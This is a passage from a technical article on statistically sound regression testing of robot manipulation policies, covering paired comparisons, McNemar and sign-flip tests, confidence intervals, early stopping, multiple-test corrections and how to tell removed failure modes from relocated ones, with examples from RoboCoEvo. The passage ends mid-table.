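If the starting states of two cases differ by less than the reset tolerance, an operator cannot reliably set up one rather than the other, and the suite needs only one of them. Cases that differ more but share a failure mode and a cause form a family. It is useful to keep several of these, but a family should not gain influence merely because the robots happened to record it often. In this invented suite, the weight of each family is its frequency in normal use times its severity:

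| Family | Cases in suite | Failures per 1,000 normal attempts | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cup grasp | 12 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Knocked-over glass | 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong drawer | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose the old version passes half the cup runs and half the glass runs, and the new version passes every cup run and no glass runs. A count of cases shows six gained and one lost. But if the cases represent normal use, the harm from cups falls from 20 to 0 while the harm from glasses rises from 20 to 40, so the total stays at 40. The frequencies must come from a random sample of normal attempts. Yu and colleagues instead give every rebuilt failure equal weight in training, regardless of its frequency or severity.

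They also leave open how to merge, prioritise and retire cases as the collection grows. Developers should remove a case if it has become invalid, for example because the robot has a new gripper or the factory no longer makes the cup, but not just because the latest version passes it. Any retraining can change any behaviour, and 20 successes in 20 runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. Developers can run passing cases less often, perhaps only before a release. They should record every removal and compare two versions only on the same set of cases, because removing hard cases raises the pass rate even if the policy hasn't improved.

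An update can also change a case's status without fixing the failure. If version 15 still misses the cup but its confidence falls from 0.93 to 0.60, the case no longer counts as confidently wrong. The monitor may now catch the failure, which is an improvement, but the robot still cannot pick up the cup. The suite keeps the case and records a separate status for each version. It also keeps cases that version 15 passes, because version 16 may fail them again.

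### Keeping test cases out of training

The cases in a suite are also useful for training because they show what the policy cannot do. Once the policy has trained on a case, however, a pass may mean only that it has memorised a movement for that layout, a problem called leakage. In each cycle of *CLIFT*, for example, the robot performs 100 rollouts per task on fixed layouts, and these rollouts are relabelled and used as training data for the next cycle. Reusing the layouts makes the cycles comparable, but from the second cycle onwards, part of any gain may come from the policy's familiarity with the layouts.

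A safer arrangement divides the cases into training cases, sibling cases and a sealed set. Suppose the cup failure has 20 variants with different positions and handle angles. Twelve could be used for training, and the other eight would be siblings, which have the same failure mode but starting states that the policy has not trained on. F4R's method of varying a rebuilt scene can produce both groups, if developers separate them before training begins. They should also keep all recordings of one incident in the same group, because two nearly identical scenes in different groups would leak as much as one shared scene.

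If the new version passes the training cases but fails the sibling cases, it has probably memorised the training layouts. If it passes both, the repair covers at least the variations in the siblings. Neither group tests the policy on other tasks. In one F4R experiment, an update that improved fruit picking made cup placing slightly worse.

The sealed set therefore contains other incidents, objects and tasks, and the people who train the policy don't see its cases. Hickok keeps 37 of the benchmark's 138 objects private for this reason. Yakefu and colleagues leave their reference episodes out of the training data. They acknowledge that developers could still tune a model to a fixed set of tests, but report no sign of this so far.

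Developers can tune a policy to the sealed cases without training on them, by using them to choose between versions. Suppose ten versions all have a true success rate of 80%, and a developer runs each on the same 50 sealed cases and picks the best. Chance alone would raise the winner's score to about 88%. Developers should therefore use the siblings to choose a version, and run only that version on the sealed cases. If they then use a sealed failure to guide a repair, they should move that case to the training group and replace it with one from a new incident.

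## Comparing the old and the new model on the same cases

In a paired run, developers test both versions of a policy on the same cases under the same conditions, then count the successes the update gained and lost. Counting is easy, but it is harder to keep the conditions equal and to judge how much the counts prove.

### Running both versions side by side

Running only the new version and comparing it with the old version's results from last month is risky, because changes in the lab can also affect the results. In tests by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts from four starting states. After a reorganisation of the lab, the same policy failed in all 8 rollouts from the same four states. If they had updated the policy between the two sessions, they would probably have blamed the update for the failures.

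Developers therefore need to test both versions in the same session, and should also mix their order. In the hardware tests of *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), which compares ways of fine-tuning a robot policy, the operator sets up one starting state and runs every variant from it in random order before moving to the next. Fading daylight or a worn gripper then affects all the variants about equally. The operator also doesn't know which variant is running.

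With five rollouts per version, a program can shuffle the ten runs of each case and hide the labels until scoring is finished. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the designer of the behaviour write the success rule and someone else apply it, because a second person is more likely to notice gaps. They also recommend keeping the people who recorded the demonstrations out of the evaluation because of the placement bias described earlier. Hiding the labels doesn't always work, because an experienced operator may soon recognise a new version that moves noticeably faster. In that case, a second person who sees only the final scene can give a fairer score.

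In simulation, developers can give both versions the same seed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that in an economic simulation, the shared seed fixes the starting conditions and random events, so any difference between the two runs comes from the change under study. This is only partly true for robot policies. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study from the Toyota Research Institute, the simulator repeats exactly for a given seed, but the policies run on graphics processors and may not behave identically each time. Simulated cases therefore need several rollouts too.

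### McNemar's exact test

Here is an invented suite of 200 cases, with one rollout per case for each version:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 125 | 15 |
| Old version fails | 25 | 35 |

The old version passes 140 cases and the new one 150. McNemar's test uses only the 40 cases on which they differ. If the update made no difference to the average success rate, each of these cases would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The chance of 15 or fewer losses in 40 tosses is

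Σ C(40, k) / 2⁴⁰ for k = 0 to 15, or about 0.077.

A split of 15 gains and 25 losses would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value is twice the one-sided value, about 0.15. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the developers cannot claim that the new version is better. They could have with 27 gains and 13 losses, which give a p-value of 0.04.

Pairing still makes the comparison more precise. The estimated improvement is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1 points. If each version had run on its own random set of 200 cases, the standard error would have been 4.5 points, and reducing it to 3.1 would have taken about 400 cases per version.

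However, the p-value, like the success rate, reflects only the balance between gains and losses. An update with 60 gains and 60 losses would have a p-value of 1. Here, the new model fails on 15 of the 140 cases (11%) where the old model succeeded.

Developers who rerun a lost case with both versions can use Fisher's exact test, which compares two separate groups of rollouts, to work out how many rollouts they need. With five new rollouts per version, 5 successes against 1 gives a p-value of 0.048, but 4 against 1 gives 0.21. With ten per version, 9 against 3 gives 0.02. Five rollouts per version are therefore enough to confirm a loss only if the case has gone from nearly always passing to nearly always failing.

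### Paired counts in LIBERO-MAX

*LIBERO-MAX* compares one policy with and without a change in the scene, rather than two versions of the policy, but it has enough pairs to show how much an average can hide. The simulator first runs a case without the change. It then restores the starting state and replays the same actions until the gripper comes near the object, when it makes a change such as moving the object, shifting the camera or adding an obstacle. The two rollouts are therefore identical up to the change.

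The benchmark has 8,000 pairs for each of 14 policies. These are the counts for three of them:

| Policy | Kept | Gained | Lost | Failed twice | Change in success rate | Share of earlier successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 4,998 | 261 | 1,376 | 1,365 | −13.9 points | 21.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3,232 | 220 | 1,909 | 2,639 | −21.1 points | 37.1% |
| SmolVLA | 916 | 287 | 1,170 | 5,627 | −11.0 points | 56.1% |

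SmolVLA has the smallest drop in success rate of all 14 policies, even though it loses the largest share of its earlier successes. It succeeded in only 26.1% of the unchanged cases, so it had few successes to lose. In one group of cases it succeeded only 0.4% of the time before the change, so its success rate there could hardly fall. Similarly, a regression suite made up entirely of the old version's failures can show repairs but not losses.

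An average can also stay nearly the same while many individual outcomes change. HiMem-WAM, a policy that combines action with prediction, succeeded in 72.5% of 1,000 cases without a camera shift and 72.6% with one. Between the two conditions, 66 successes became failures and 67 failures became successes. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1, even though 9% of the original successes became failures. Rerunning the unchanged scenes would show how many of these flips occur without any camera shift.

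With so many pairs, the test also detects very small effects. For π0.5, which had 1,637 flips, a net change of 81 cases, or 1 percentage point, would have been significant. In a suite of this size, a significant result is therefore weak evidence that the change is large enough to matter.

### Several rollouts of the same case

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose a suite has 40 cases and each version runs five times on each, which again makes 200 pairs. The update gains 30 and loses 10, and the test gives a p-value of 0.002. But if the gains come from six cases that flipped in all five pairs, and the losses from two such cases, only eight cases have changed, and a split of six to two gives a p-value of 0.29.

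*Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) deals with this problem in an experiment that ran a VLA with and without a corrective add-on, three times per seed. Because McNemar's test could give p-values that are too small, the study relies mainly on a bootstrap. A program draws seeds at random, with replacement, until it has as many as in the original set, and keeps each seed's three pairs together. It then recalculates the difference in success rate. After 20,000 repetitions, the spread of the results gives a confidence interval. For a regression suite, the program would draw cases instead of seeds.

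A sign-flip test gives a p-value for the same kind of data. *VoLo* (2026), which describes a system for long manipulation tasks, uses one with three trials per task. The test takes the difference between each case's success rates under the two versions. If the update had no effect, the labels "old" and "new" are interchangeable, so each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The p-value is the share of all possible sign combinations for which the differences add up to a total at least as far from zero as the observed total.

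Suppose each version runs five rollouts on each of six cases, and the new version has 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 more successes than the old one on five cases and one fewer on the sixth. The net gain is 11 successes. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign signs to the six differences, and six of them give a net change of at least 11 in either direction. The p-value is therefore 6/64, or 0.09, even though the success rate rose by 37 percentage points. With six cases, the p-value cannot go below 2/64, or 0.03, however many rollouts each case has.

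The same method works for groups of related cases. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that configure software, has 14 families of tasks and flips the signs of a whole family together. In a robot suite, the 20 variants of the missed cup grasp would form one family. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), which tests the memory of software agents, flips the signs of all three repeats of a case together.

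If developers can afford only 200 pairs, they have to choose between more cases and more rollouts per case. With N cases and m rollouts of each version per case, the standard error of the average change is

√((B + W/m) / N),

where B is the variance of the true change between cases and W is the variance that chance adds to one pair. With an invented B of 0.04 and W of 0.4, 200 cases with one pair each give a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, and 40 cases with five pairs each give 5.5. More cases are therefore better for estimating the average, but only repeated rollouts can show what happened to an individual case.

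### Confidence intervals and failures that never appear

A success rate from a few dozen rollouts is a rough estimate. NVIDIA gives an example in its description of RoboLab, a simulated benchmark of 120 tabletop tasks. If a policy succeeds in 90% of 70 rollouts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 rollouts, it narrows to between 88.0% and 91.8%.

These figures come from the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution. The lower limit is the true success rate at which 63 or more successes in 70 rollouts would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 63 or fewer would occur that often.

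*RoboLab* (2026), the benchmark's paper, warns against comparing policies on single tasks with ten rollouts each, because the confidence interval is then about 30 points either way near a 50% success rate. It recommends at least 100 rollouts per task, which narrows the interval to about 10 points either way. Near 90%, the paper gives 19 points either way for ten rollouts, which would put the upper limit above 100%. The exact interval for 9 successes in 10 is 55.5% to 99.7%.

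Developers should not compare two versions by checking whether their intervals overlap. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* points out that two intervals can overlap even when a proper test finds a difference between the policies. Suppose there are again 30 gains and 10 losses, but this time from 200 different cases. If the old version passed 140 cases and the new one 160, their intervals overlap, at about 63% to 76% and 74% to 85%, yet McNemar's p-value is 0.002.

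A failure that never appears in n runs may still be possible. The upper end of the two-sided 95% interval for its rate is

1 − 0.025^(1/n).

If none of n runs fails, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language-model training, calculates a limit of 36.9% for an outcome that never occurred in eight runs. Developers who care only about the upper limit can put the whole 5% chance of error on that side by replacing 0.025 with 0.05. The limit is then close to 3/n, so 100 clean runs rule out failure rates above about 3%, 300 rule out rates above 1%, and 3,000 rule out rates above 0.1%. At Pantograph's pace, 3,000 runs would take four weeks on six robots.

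Testers can easily conclude too soon that an update has fixed a rare failure. If the old version dropped a glass in 2% of attempts, an unchanged policy would still have a 13% chance of dropping none in 100 attempts.

### Stopping a comparison early

If a new version fails almost every case in the first hour, developers will want to stop testing rather than continue for three more days. But McNemar's test and other ordinary tests require them to fix the number of rollouts in advance. If they check the p-value after every few rollouts and stop as soon as it drops below 0.05, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. For normally distributed data, five evenly spaced checks raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. Adding rollouts because the first result was inconclusive also raises the rate.

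*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a test that allows a check after every pair of rollouts. Before the robot moves, developers choose the acceptable false-alarm rate and the maximum number of rollouts per version, and a program works out whether to stop or continue for every possible pair of success totals after each rollout. The program divides the permitted false-alarm risk evenly over the rollouts and, within that limit, makes the set of results that justify stopping as large as possible.

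One of their experiments, which closely resembles an update, compared two checkpoints from a single training run, one after 10,000 training steps and the other after 70,000 more. The earlier checkpoint folded a towel in 56% of 50 rollouts and the later one in 92%. With STEP, the testers could have stopped after 19 rollouts per checkpoint. If they had set the maximum at 500 instead of 50, they would have needed 23, so a generous maximum adds few rollouts when the difference is large.

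Small differences still take many rollouts to detect. In another experiment by Snyder and colleagues, two VLAs put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 rollouts each, and neither STEP nor the other sequential tests could tell them apart. In simulation, STEP needed 131 rollouts per policy to distinguish success rates of 40.0% and 56.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend early stopping to tasks with partial credit. Their test, N-SCORE, keeps a running measure of evidence X that starts at 1. After each pair of rollouts, it multiplies X by

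1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old versions, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that may depend only on earlier pairs. If the new version is no better, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Developers can therefore stop and declare the new version better as soon as X reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. To test for a decline, they swap the two scores.

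With ξ fixed at 0.5, each gain multiplies X by 1.5 and each loss halves it, so eight gains without a loss are enough to push X past 20 and stop the test. The 25 gains and 15 losses from the first example would bring X to only 3.5, even with ξ fixed at 0.25, the best value for those counts.

Partial credit can greatly reduce the number of rollouts needed to compare policies. On five simulated tasks, a fixed plan used 2,000 rollouts, STEP used 1,280 with binary success-or-failure scores, and N-SCORE used 598 with partial credit for completed subtasks. On five hardware tasks, the three methods used 500, 376 and 286, and an older method with partial credit used 260. But a higher average score does not prove that the robot finishes the task more often. In an apple-cutting task, partial credit separated the policies after 29 rollouts each, while the binary results were still inconclusive after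 50.

These tests assume that every trial is an independent draw from the same distribution. Developers with a fixed suite should at least run the cases in random order, because starting with the easy ones would distort the early results. Stopping early also conflicts with regression testing in a more basic way. If the overall comparison stops after 19 of 200 cases, any of the 181 unchecked cases may be one that the old model passes and the new one fails. Early stopping works well for rejecting a clearly worse version, but an update that looks good still has to go through the whole suite.

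### Testing many failure modes at once

Developers usually want to know which failure modes became more common, as well as whether the overall success rate changed. If they test each of 20 independent modes at a significance threshold of 0.05 and the update affected none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.0025. Holm's method gives the same protection and detects more. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. Only the first is significant under Bonferroni, because the threshold for four tests is 0.0125. The second is also significant under Holm's method, because 0.015 is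 below 0.05/3, and the method stops at the third.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with early stopping to rank several policies, which a team might need to do when it has many candidate checkpoints (twenty make 190 pairs). Each comparison starts with a share of the permitted risk, and once it is decided, its share passes to the comparisons still open. In one test with four policies, this method needed about half as many hardware trials as the Bonferroni correction.

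Developers can use simulated results to decide how to divide the risk at the start, and the ranking remains valid even if those predictions are wrong. However, good predictions may not save many trials. In a towel-folding test where the predictions correlated strongly with the real results, they reduced the number of trials only from 204 to 195.

Corrections reduce false alarms but make real losses harder to detect. At a threshold of 0.0025, McNemar's test flags a failure mode only if it has at least ten losses, even when there are no gains. Few suites have that many cases of a rare, serious failure. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* corrects for the number of policies in each comparison but not for the number of tasks, on the grounds that the resulting thresholds would be too strict.

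A regression team can instead give serious failure modes a larger share of the permitted false-alarm risk before testing. If the total is 0.05, for example, three modes that can injure someone could each have a significance threshold of 0.01, with the remaining 0.02 divided among the other 17. The team can also use the first run to list every mode that seems worse, then test only those on new rollouts, so that the correction for multiple tests has to cover only the listed modes.

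### Showing that losses are small

Suppose a suite has 20 cases, and the new version fails five that the old one passed but passes none that the old one failed. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.06, so the developers could report "no significant regression" although a quarter of the suite has changed from success to failure. This is more likely to happen with smaller suites.

To show that an update did little harm, developers need a non-inferiority test. They set a margin, the largest loss they would accept, and the update passes only if the confidence interval excludes any larger loss. In the suite of 200 cases with 25 gains and 15 losses, the 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from about −1 to +11 percentage points. With a margin of 5 points, the developers can conclude that the new version is not meaningfully worse on average, but not that it is better.

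The comparison needs a margin for the share of earlier successes lost, as well as one for the average success rate. The new version failed 15 of the 140 cases that the old version passed. The one-sided 95% upper limit for this loss rate is about 16%, so the new version would not meet a margin of 10%. To show with the same confidence that the loss rate is below 2%, the new version would have to pass 149 such cases with no failures. If its true loss rate were 1%, it would pass all 149 only 22% of the time.

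Some of the 15 losses may only reflect lucky passes by the old version, so developers should compare the new version with a second run of the old one. Suppose the old version fails 12 of the 140 cases in that run, and the new version also fails five of those. That leaves 10 cases that only the new version fails and 7 that only the rerun fails. The extra loss is 3 cases, or 2 percentage points, with an upper limit of about 7 points. The update may have done very little harm, but developers still cannot rule out an extra loss of 5 points or more.

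*Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* notes that correcting for multiple testing would widen all its confidence intervals, so its findings of no significant difference would stand but its findings of equivalence might not. Developers who want to list which of 20 failure modes stayed within their margins therefore need a correction and more rollouts. If they plan to release the update only when all 20 pass, they can test each mode at 5% without a correction, because a harmful update would have to pass the test for the mode it made worse.

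## Telling removed failures from relocated ones

Suppose an old policy missed the blue cup in nine of ten runs and the new one misses it in none. Paired runs can show that this change is unlikely to be due to chance. But the robot may now drop the cup on the way to the shelf, or knock over a glass it used to leave alone. To detect such new failures, developers need to record what each version does at every step and compare failure modes as well as scores.

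### Six results of an update

| Result | Example | Measurement that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| The failure is avoided | The gripper catches the cup first time | Misses fall as a share of the attempts that reach the grasp |
| The robot recovers | The gripper misses, tries again and catches the cup | Misses stay as common, but the robot completes the grasp after more of them |
| A later failure is exposed | The robot now gets to the shelf more often and drops the cup there, as the old version sometimes did | Drops rise as a share of all attempts, but not as a share of attempts that reach the shelf |
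| A new mode replaces the old one | The gripper knocks the cup over instead of missing it | A mode that was absent or rare appears in the cases where the old one occurred, so failures of all kinds at the grasp fall less than misses do |
| Another task or condition gets worse | The robot catches the cup but now opens the wrong drawer | Successes turn into failures in other tasks or conditions |
| Failures become confident | The robot still misses, at a confidence of 0.95 instead of 0.60 | A larger share of failures is above the fixed confidence threshold |

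A single update can produce several of these results. Suppose the new version runs once on each of 20 cases in which the old version almost always missed the cup. It succeeds on the first try in 9, misses but recovers in 3, drops the cup at the shelf in 4 and knocks it over in 4. No attempt ends in a missed grasp, so a developer who checks only for that failure would report a complete repair, even though 8 of the 20 attempts still fail.

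Avoided and recovered failures both end in success, but a recovery takes extra time and gives the robot another chance to disturb the scene. Recovery can improve without training aimed at it. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* reports that the 2026 policy tried to recover more often and with less hesitation than its 2025 predecessor, though the 2026 policy's training data contained no recovery examples. Developers therefore need to count recoveries even when an update was meant to do something else.

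In the same paper, the average score (the share of goal conditions met) on the 50 tasks that both versions attempted rose from 0.260 to 0.371, but the score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 to 0. The update may not be the main cause, because in seven of the ten test scenes from 2026, the bacon tray was on a fridge shelf about 41 cm lower than in the demonstrations. However, the score was also zero in the other three. Running the 2025 version on the 2026 scenes would show how much of the loss came from the lower shelf.

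A rise in confidence is easy to overlook because outcomes and failure modes may stay the same, even though a confidence-based monitor would miss more failures.

### The two rates of a failure mode

The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that fail with a given mode. The rate on reaching the step is the share that fail with it among attempts that get as far as the step where it can occur. They are related by

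rate per attempt = share of attempts that reach the step × rate on reaching the step.

Suppose the old version reaches the shelf in 40 of 100 attempts and drops the cup there in 10. The new version reaches the shelf in 80 of 100 and drops the cup there in 20. The drop rate per attempt has doubled from 10% to 20%, but the drop rate among attempts that reach the shelf is still 25%. The update has exposed an existing weakness by reaching the shelf more often. If the new version had reached the shelf only 40 times and dropped the cup in 20, the drop rate per attempt would also be 20%, but the rate among attempts that reach the shelf would have doubled to 50%. In that case, the policy would have become worse at placing cups.

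Medical statisticians call this problem competing risks. A treatment that prevents heart attacks leaves more people alive to develop cancer, so cancer cases can rise even if the treatment doesn't cause them. *Methods of competing risks flexible parametric modeling for estimation of the risk* explains that a factor can raise the risk of an event directly or by making competing events rarer. *Competing risks and the clinical community* recommends using the rate among people still at risk to judge whether a treatment works, and the absolute risk to predict what will happen to a patient. For a robot, the failure rate among attempts that reach the step better shows whether the policy's skill there has changed, while the rate across all attempts shows how often to expect the failure.

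Published figures don't always make clear which rate they give. In *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the "stage-wise success rate" of a step is the share of trials that complete it, out of all trials whose goal includes that step, even those that failed earlier. If a robot's success at the first step rises from 10 to 18 of 20 trials and it still completes the second step in half of the trials that reach it, its stage-wise success rate for the second step rises from 25% to 45%.

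A failure type's share of all failures can also mislead. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) tests AI agents that control simulated robots. Losing hold of an object accounted for a larger share of failures for GPT-6 Astra than for any other agent. But GPT-6 Astra also reached more steps that required a grasp, and it lost hold of the object in 5.6% of them, compared with 7.5% for the other seven agents. This difference could be due to chance.

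To calculate the rate on reaching a step, developers need a rule for when an attempt has reached it. The rule should depend on the objects and not on the arm's motion. When a robot misses a bowl and moves its empty gripper to the plate, as in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, it seems to be placing the bowl but has not completed the grasp. In simulation, a program can apply the rule. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, divide each task into ordered steps and check the simulator's state until the current step is complete, then move on to the next. If R<sub>k</sub> is the share of attempts that complete at least k steps, the failure rate of step k among attempts that reach it is

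1 − R<sub>k</sub> / R<sub>k−1</sub>, with R<sub>0</sub> = 1.

Their tests of a VLA called GR00T N1.5 show that two changes can lower the success rate equally but cause a different mix of failures. A moderate camera shift and a slight blur of the images each lowered it by 18.8 percentage points. The robot never got past the first step in 19.0% of the attempts that the camera shift turned from successes into failures, compared with 36.4% for the blur. Two versions of a policy could likewise have equal success rates but a different mix of failures.

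### When harder attempts reach the step

The failure rate among attempts that reach a step can also mislead, because an update changes which attempts reach it. Suppose an old version reaches the shelf only in 50 easy scenes and drops the cup in 10 of them, a rate of 20%. The new version reaches the shelf in the same 50 scenes and drops the cup in only 5. It also reaches the shelf in 40 harder scenes, for example with the cup close to a wall, and drops it in 20. Its overall rate is 25 of 90, or 28%. The failure rate at the shelf has risen, even though it halved in the 50 scenes where both versions reach the shelf.

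Developers can avoid this distortion by comparing only the cases in which both versions reach the step. *Embodied First Exam* applies this idea to two settings. In the easier setting, agents know the exact position of every object and can restart as often as they like. In the harder one, they have only the robot's sensors. The failure rate at precise steps, such as fitting parts together, was 24 to 46 percentage points higher in the harder setting, depending on the type of step. Among steps that the same agent reached on the same task in both settings, the failure rate rose by 25 points for precise steps and 15 for coarse ones.

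Newly arriving attempts can also be easier than the old ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, ran 100 simulated household attempts before and after adding tools for planning, memory and positioning to a robot. The VLA's weights stayed the same, so this was not an update in the usual sense, but the same kind of table works for two versions of a policy:

| Before | Success after | Planning failure after | Navigation failure after | Handling failure after |
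|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (19) | 17 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Planning failure (17) | 9 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Navigation failure (21) | 12 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Handling failure (43) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 34 |

Successes rose from 19 to 47, but handling failures also rose, from 43 to 47. Twelve of the 47 handling failures came from attempts that had previously failed in planning or navigation. Wang and colleagues caution that the table does not show whether the robot's failure rate in handling changed.

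If every success and every handling failure counts as an attempt that reached handling, the failure rate at handling fell from 43 of 62 (69%) to 47 of 94 (50%). It fell less, from 43 (70%) to 35 (57%), among the 61 attempts that reached handling both times. Of the 33 attempts that reached handling only the second time, 12 failed (36%), which lowered the overall rate. These estimates are rough because the tasks alternate between driving and handling, so an attempt that ended in a navigation failure may already have handled several objects.

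Even when testers compare the same cases, they can blame the wrong step. *ReTrace* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that had to insert a plug. It grasped, lifted and turned the plug successfully, but its grip left the wrist camera lower than the prongs, so the camera risked hitting something during insertion. The robot succeeded on its third attempt, after learning to tilt the gripper by 0.9 radians before grasping. If an update removed such a tilt from a policy, grasps might succeed as often as before while the changed grip made more insertions fail.

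To locate such a fault, testers could have the old version bring the plug to the socket and the new version insert it, then swap the two. If the new version succeeds from the old version's grip but fails from its own, the fault is in the new grip.

### Two rounds of updates in RoboCoEvo

*RoboCoEvo* measures specific failure modes across two updates on three simulated benchmarks. BEHAVIOR-1K provides six long household tasks, and the starting policy is the winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge. RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 two-arm tabletop tasks and starts with the policy π0.5. RoboCasa has ten kitchen tasks and starts with XR-1. Each task has 50 test attempts, or 40 on BEHAVIOR-1K.

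In each round, GPT-6 Astra reviews a sample of failed rollouts and groups those that stall at the same step in the same way. For each group, it then writes a detector, a program that searches a recorded rollout for that group's failure mode using the positions of the robot and objects and facts such as whether a jar is open. Detectors run after the rollout has ended, unlike a monitor that can stop the robot.

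The agent also writes a recovery program for each mode and accepts the program only if it completes the failed step in at least 70% of the failure scenes set aside for testing. Half of the training data consists of successful recoveries from the recorded failures and altered copies of them, and the other half consists of the original demonstrations. The updated policy then runs without the agent.

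| Benchmark and version | Full success | Attempts with a targeted mode | Occurrences followed by recovery | Attempts that fail with a targeted mode | Attempts that fail without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR-1K, start | 23% | 73% | 28% | 62.9% | 14.2% |
| After round 1 | 29% | 69% | 44% | 54.2% | 16.7% |
| After round 2 | 34% | 82% | 56% | 53.8% | 12.1% |
| RoboTwin, start | 79% | 29% | 18% | 18.8% | 2.1% |
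| After round 1 | 90% | 16% | 54% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| After round 2 | 93% | 19% | 54% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| RoboCasa, start | 79% | 30% | 35% | 17.6% | 2.8% |
| After round 1 | 88% | 22% | 46% | 9.9% | 1.4% |
| After round 2 | 91% | 24% | 62% | 7.7% | 1.4% |

A targeted mode is one for which the researchers generated recovery examples. The rows for round 2 use revised detectors that look for a different set of modes, so a rise from 69% to 82% does not necessarily mean that the policy made more mistakes.

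On RoboTwin, the first update helped the policy both avoid targeted failure modes and recover from them. Before the update, 29% of attempts contained a targeted mode and 65% of those failed because of it, so targeted modes caused about 19% of all attempts to fail. After the update, 16% of attempts contained a targeted mode and 38% of those failed because of it, or 6% of all attempts. Better avoidance alone would have reduced the 19% to about 10%, and better recovery alone to about 11%. On BEHAVIOR-1K, the first update only reduced the share of attempts with targeted modes from 73% to 69%, so most of the gain came from recovery.

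The averages also include many modes that did not improve. In round one, failures did not fall for 14 of 98 modes on RoboTwin, 19 of 48 on RoboCasa and 8 of 22 on BEHAVIOR-1K, or 41 of 168 in total. Many of these modes were rare. Among modes that initially caused at least 5% of a task's attempts to fail, only 5 of 66 on RoboTwin and 4 of 20 on RoboCasa did not improve. On BEHAVIOR-1K, however, 7 of 20 did not.

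Chance can raise or lower these counts. With 50 attempts per task, a mode that caused one failure at the start can easily cause one or two the next time. When common modes are selected for their high starting rates, some of those rates are likely to fall even without an update.

The largest reductions are too big for chance to explain. On RoboTwin, the starting policy hovered over a bell without pressing it in 69% of attempts, and the updated policy never failed that way. In round two, 50 of 86 failure modes became less frequent on RoboTwin, as did 19 of 29 on RoboCasa. On BEHAVIOR-1K, a robot putting away Halloween decorations stalled at closed drawers with both hands full in 60% of attempts before round two and 30% after it.

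In the mousetrap task, a successful repair added little to full success. After round one, attempts that failed because the robot would not release the traps fell from 9 of 40 (22.5%) to 1 (2.5%), but full successes rose only from 8 (20%) to 10 (25%). Failures without the release problem therefore increased from 23 to 29. The totals alone cannot show whether the additional failures were exposed by the repair, replaced the old ones, or were due to chance. After round two, full success was 18%, slightly below the starting policy, although the average share of goal conditions met had risen from 0.54 to 0.66.

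An update that targets real failures can also make a policy much worse. For a task in which the robot puts three cans in a bin, the researchers tried several kinds of training data in roughly equal amounts:

| Added training data | Share of goal conditions met | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 43% |
| More successful demonstrations | 0.64 | 35% |
| A separately written recovery for each failure | 0.27 | 20% |
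| The same, with altered copies of each failure | 0.48 | 38% |
| One shared recovery program per mode | 0.76 | 50% |
| The same, with altered copies of each failure | 0.84 | 58% |

The separate recoveries solved similar failures in many different ways, which *RoboCoEvo* suggests made them hard to learn from. Each row comes from 40 test attempts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But a fall from 43% to 20% would be serious in any release.

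The share of attempts that failed without a targeted failure mode rose after round one on two of the three benchmarks, from 14.2% to 16.7% on BEHAVIOR-1K and from 2.1% to 4.0% on RoboTwin. The rise on BEHAVIOR-1K is about six of 240 attempts, which could be chance. On RoboTwin, these untargeted failures grew from about 10% of all failures to 40%. Targeted failures fell by 12.8 percentage points, but total failures fell by only 10.9 because untargeted ones rose by 1.9.

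These experiments did not test for two of the six results. The researchers did not measure confidence, so a policy may have become more confident in some of its failures. They also collected failures on every task they tested, and on BEHAVIOR-1K they trained a separate copy of the policy for each task. Repairing one household task therefore could not damage another, although it could in a robot that uses one policy for every task.

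### Canning meat

The BEHAVIOR-1K task of canning meat has a fixed order. The robot opens a cabinet, takes out a jar, opens its lid, fetches a sausage and puts it in the jar. The first three rows below come from *RoboCoEvo*, and the next two follow from them:

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never takes out the jar | 51% | 12% | 3% |
| Takes out the jar but never opens the lid | 24% | 40% | 18% |
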